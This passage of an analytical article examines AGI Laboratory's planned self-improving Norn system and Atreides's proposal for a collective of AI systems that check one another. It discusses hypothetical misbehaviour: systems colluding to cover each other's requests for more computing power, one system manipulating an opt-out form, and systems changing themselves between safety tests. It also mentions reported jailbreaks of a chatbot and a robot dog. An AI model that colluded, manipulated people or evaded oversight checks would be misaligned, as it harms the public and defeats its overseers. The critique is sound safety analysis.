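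AGI Laboratory is designing Norn to meet Atreides's high standard for AGI, which requires a system to work in real time, scale its computing power as needed, and improve its own code. These improvements could compound, because a system that gets better at programming could also get better at finding further improvements.

Uplift's memory limit shows why the laboratory wants scaling. *The Complex Chaos of Cognitive Biases and Emotional Observers* (Atreides, 2023) reports that Uplift's graph grew from less than 1 gigabyte to more than 1.6 terabytes, but the system could load at most 64 gigabytes into its working memory, so by the end it could load no more than 4% of its graph at once. People also use only a small part of what they know at any moment, but the limit would matter for a job like checking a whole body of law for loopholes.

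Atreides did not explain on the podcast how the mediators would fit into real-time operation. A person who needs ten minutes to read a problem and comment on it would hold up a system that works in seconds. The mediators could contribute to only some decisions, or comment afterwards.

To make Norn self-improving, the laboratory seems to rely partly on existing software. Atreides describes a new component that would let Norn communicate with almost anything on a computer network and extend its own abilities while running. AGI Laboratory also mentions a major new component, probably the same one, that took ten years to develop and that major financial firms have used. Their use of it is some evidence that the component is reliable, but probably not that it can support self-improvement, since financial software does not normally redesign itself. The laboratory says one of its members wholly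 owns the component, so an investor would want to know the terms on which the company can use it.

### Why the laboratory is rebuilding the software

On the podcast, Atreides said the rebuild was needed because of the shortcuts that had got Uplift running early. Earlier, writing as Kyrtin on the Effective Altruism Forum, he had said that Uplift was slow and unable to scale "by design, for due diligence and research purposes". Both explanations can be true, since a small team might choose a simple framework partly because it is safer. But if the limits were a safety measure, Norn removes that measure, and the laboratory needs another.

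The hardest part to rebuild is the graph database, the software that stores the system's knowledge. ICOM attaches emotional values to every concept and to each of its "surfaces", where it connects to other concepts. Atreides reports that one concept in Uplift had more than 1,500 surfaces. With one value per surface for each of eight basic emotions, that concept had more than 12,000 values, which the system kept changing as it learned.

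Atreides said that the team took a list of 20 criteria to the top graph-database suppliers, who all said they couldn't or wouldn't meet them. He did not list the criteria, so it is hard to tell whether the task was technically beyond the suppliers or just not worth doing for one small customer. The team then "filed a patent for the way of doing it", presumably a way of building a database that meets the criteria. Atreides gave no number, date or country for the filing. A patent application can protect an idea before anyone has made it work, and he said the engineering was still to be done.

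### Funding and progress

Little public information is available about funding. Bouncewatch's *Norn.ai*, an entry in a database of startups, lists six employees and a single investment of $100,000, dated May 1, 2021, when Uplift was still running. According to the entry, commercial deployment of the eighth generation will follow funding. In an undated statement that was online by May 2024, AGI Laboratory said it was moving into a Series A round, usually a startup's first large investment from venture capital firms. Neither source indicates that the round closed.

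Atreides says that Uplift's cloud resources cost less than $200 a month, or about $6,000 over two and a half years. Engineers cost far more, and $100,000 would pay for one experienced American software engineer for less than a year. Atreides's VentureBeat biography gave 2023 as the date for a commercial launch, and a shortage of money could explain much of the delay.

The latest dated evidence on Norn is the podcast from November 18, 2025, in which Atreides described infrastructure that the team still had to build. AGI Laboratory does not appear to have announced a release or published a test of Norn in 2026.

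### Many systems that check one another

When Kelley first tried to recruit him in 2018, Atreides asked whether the planned system would choose human extinction or the killing of millions of people to prevent it. Atreides says he joined because of Kelley's answer. In February 2021, he put the question to Uplift through a function that bypassed the mediators, and got back two labels, "no Kobayashi maru" and "save the millions". The Kobayashi Maru is a no-win test in *Star Trek* that Captain Kirk beats by finding a third option, so Atreides took the reply as a refusal to accept either choice. Reports of Uplift answering without its mediators are rare, but this six-word reply leaves most of the reasoning unexplained.

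Norn would rewrite itself, so its ethics would have to improve in step with its intelligence, which is the hardest version of the alignment problem. On the podcast, he proposed building many systems, each with a seed drawn from a different human philosophy or culture, and joining them in a collective. Each system would be aligned with the people it served but accountable to all the others, and he expects this accountability to align the group with humanity as a whole. He compared it to the European Union or the United Nations, "except where people are held accountable". The proposal develops his idea in *Philosophy 2.0* of building philosophies into separate machines.

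Suppose a government wants more organ donors and consults three such systems. The first has a seed based on individual liberty, the second on duty to the community, and the third on a religion that requires burying the body whole. The community system proposes making everyone a donor by default. The liberty system agrees as long as people can easily opt out, and the religious system asks for an automatic exemption for believers.

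The community system then improves its own code and gets much better at predicting behaviour. It works out that it could double the number of donors by making the opt-out form hard to find. The other two systems see this plan in its graph and reject it. Atreides wants systems to be able to hold a cleverer one to a standard it might have dropped on its own.

But suppose all three seeds include the same medical handbook, which describes a faulty test for brain death. All three systems would approve taking organs from patients who might have recovered. Their different philosophies would not prevent this, because the mistake is about medicine.

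Norn systems would share a basic design and a small group of developers, and Atreides said the laboratory plans to start its systems with a large body of writing on psychology and cognitive bias. Even a few shared mistakes would greatly increase the share of harmful plans that every system misses. If five systems each miss one harmful plan in five, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only about one plan in 3,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If one harmful plan in ten exploits a flaw they all share, all five will miss at least one in ten, however many similar systems join them.

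Moral mistakes can also be widespread. In 1700, most large societies accepted slavery, and a collective of systems drawn from their philosophies would probably have accepted it. The few systems that objected would have looked biased. Atreides could answer that more intelligent systems would see through the prejudice, but then it would be corrected by their intelligence rather than by their diversity, as he claims.

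Collusion is a different danger because the systems might recognise the harm they were doing. If all of them were seeking more computing power, each might ignore the others' exaggerated requests in return for the same favour.

Gorman came close to asking about this on the podcast when he asked what would keep human flaws out of the systems and whether people should worry about machines that improve themselves. Atreides replied that the issue was more complicated, then talked about problems too complex for humans to solve. He did not say what would make the systems correct one another.

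He gives two partial answers in the 2023 preprint. One draws on research showing that a single highly narcissistic member can spoil a human group's performance. Atreides argues that ICOM systems can overcome such problems because, unlike people, they can share their full experience and current emotional states. This would help honest systems understand one another, but it could also gradually erase the differences that made them useful as checks. Atreides knows that groups do badly when one perspective dominates, and each system's daily work with its own people might keep it distinct, but he does not show that this would be enough.

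His other answer is better because it depends less on the systems policing one another. Developers would limit each system to one scale and test it thoroughly before letting it grow to the next. They could then erase its memory of the test. A system that failed would get more education before trying again.

Atreides says that realistic testing would need the help of similar systems. Those systems could cover for one another, but he does not discuss collusion in the preprint. A test result also applies only to the version tested. The new component is meant to let Norn extend itself "without recompiling or deployments", the steps at which engineers normally check new software. For the tiers to work, the laboratory would have to stop a system from changing itself between tests, or retest it after every important change.

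### Language models, GPUs and the bubble

On the podcast, Atreides harshly criticized the rest of the AI industry. He described LLM-based systems and agents as "a very poor imitation of humans" and said that whenever experts look closely at these systems' work, they find that the systems can't do it. In 2023, he had argued that LLMs neither learn nor understand, because they only predict the next piece of text and gain nothing lasting from their work. Lacking lasting memory would be a serious limitation in a colleague, but a system without it can still solve a given problem.

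He also thinks companies are building the wrong data centres. Most LLMs run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of calculations at once. Atreides calls this brute force and says real intelligence does not work that way. ICOM relies mainly on ordinary computer memory, which he says uses over 95% less electricity than GPUs and lasts two or three times as long. He thinks the giant data centres now being planned will stand idle, each "a very expensive paperweight", though he expects some demand for GPUs to remain.

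The electricity comparison is misleading because memory holds data while a processor does the calculating. A fair test would measure all the energy each system uses to finish the same task to the same standard. For the prediction to come true, ICOM or something like it would also have to replace LLMs for most of what customers now do with them, and Norn is not yet on sale.

When Gorman asked about money circulating among the big technology companies, Atreides said that AI was "definitely a bubble". He blamed the false belief that GPUs would power the future.

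His claim that LLM-based systems fail whenever experts look closely was already too sweeping when he made it. In July 2025, four months before the podcast, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The contest's expert graders found the five solutions correct and judged the model's work to be of gold-medal standard, though Atreides could still say that the model doesn't understand mathematics. The bubble claim is harder to check because he did not say when the bubble would burst or how far prices would have to fall.

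### Jobs and badly built AI

Atreides sees "no job apocalypse on the horizon". He said on the podcast that new kinds of work have always appeared, because there is always more to do. He wants an AGI to act as the brain of a company and care about the employees as a person cares about their fingers. It would gradually move people into work that suits them better, helping the company avoid layoffs, which damage trust and morale.

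The historical argument is weaker for AGI than for earlier machines. When tractors replaced farm workers, people moved into jobs that tractors couldn't do. By Atreides's own definition, an AGI can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the average person, so it could probably do many of the new jobs too. A company that kept all its staff might also lose customers to a cheaper rival that didn't. He said he could see no scenario in which AGI takes all the jobs, but unemployment of 30% would be a disaster even with most people still in work.

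He is more persuasive about the danger of giving important tasks to poor systems, a warning that doesn't depend on his claims about ICOM. He said that he cringed when he read about plans to put LLM-based software into a nuclear programme, and he also objects to most military uses. He said that security researchers can break such systems in seconds or minutes, citing a chatbot that offered a loan at 0% interest and a robot dog with a flamethrower that turned on its operator.

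Atreides is less fair to people who worry about more capable machines. He wrote in *The Human Governance Problem* that those who raise the loudest alarms about AI safety tend to be those most controlled by news feeds and similar systems, and that they transfer their fear of these systems to imaginary future ones. Even if that explained their fear, the fear could still be justified.

Atreides wants Norn to advise governments and help run companies, which are high-stakes tasks. He plans to give it first to people whose job is to break software.
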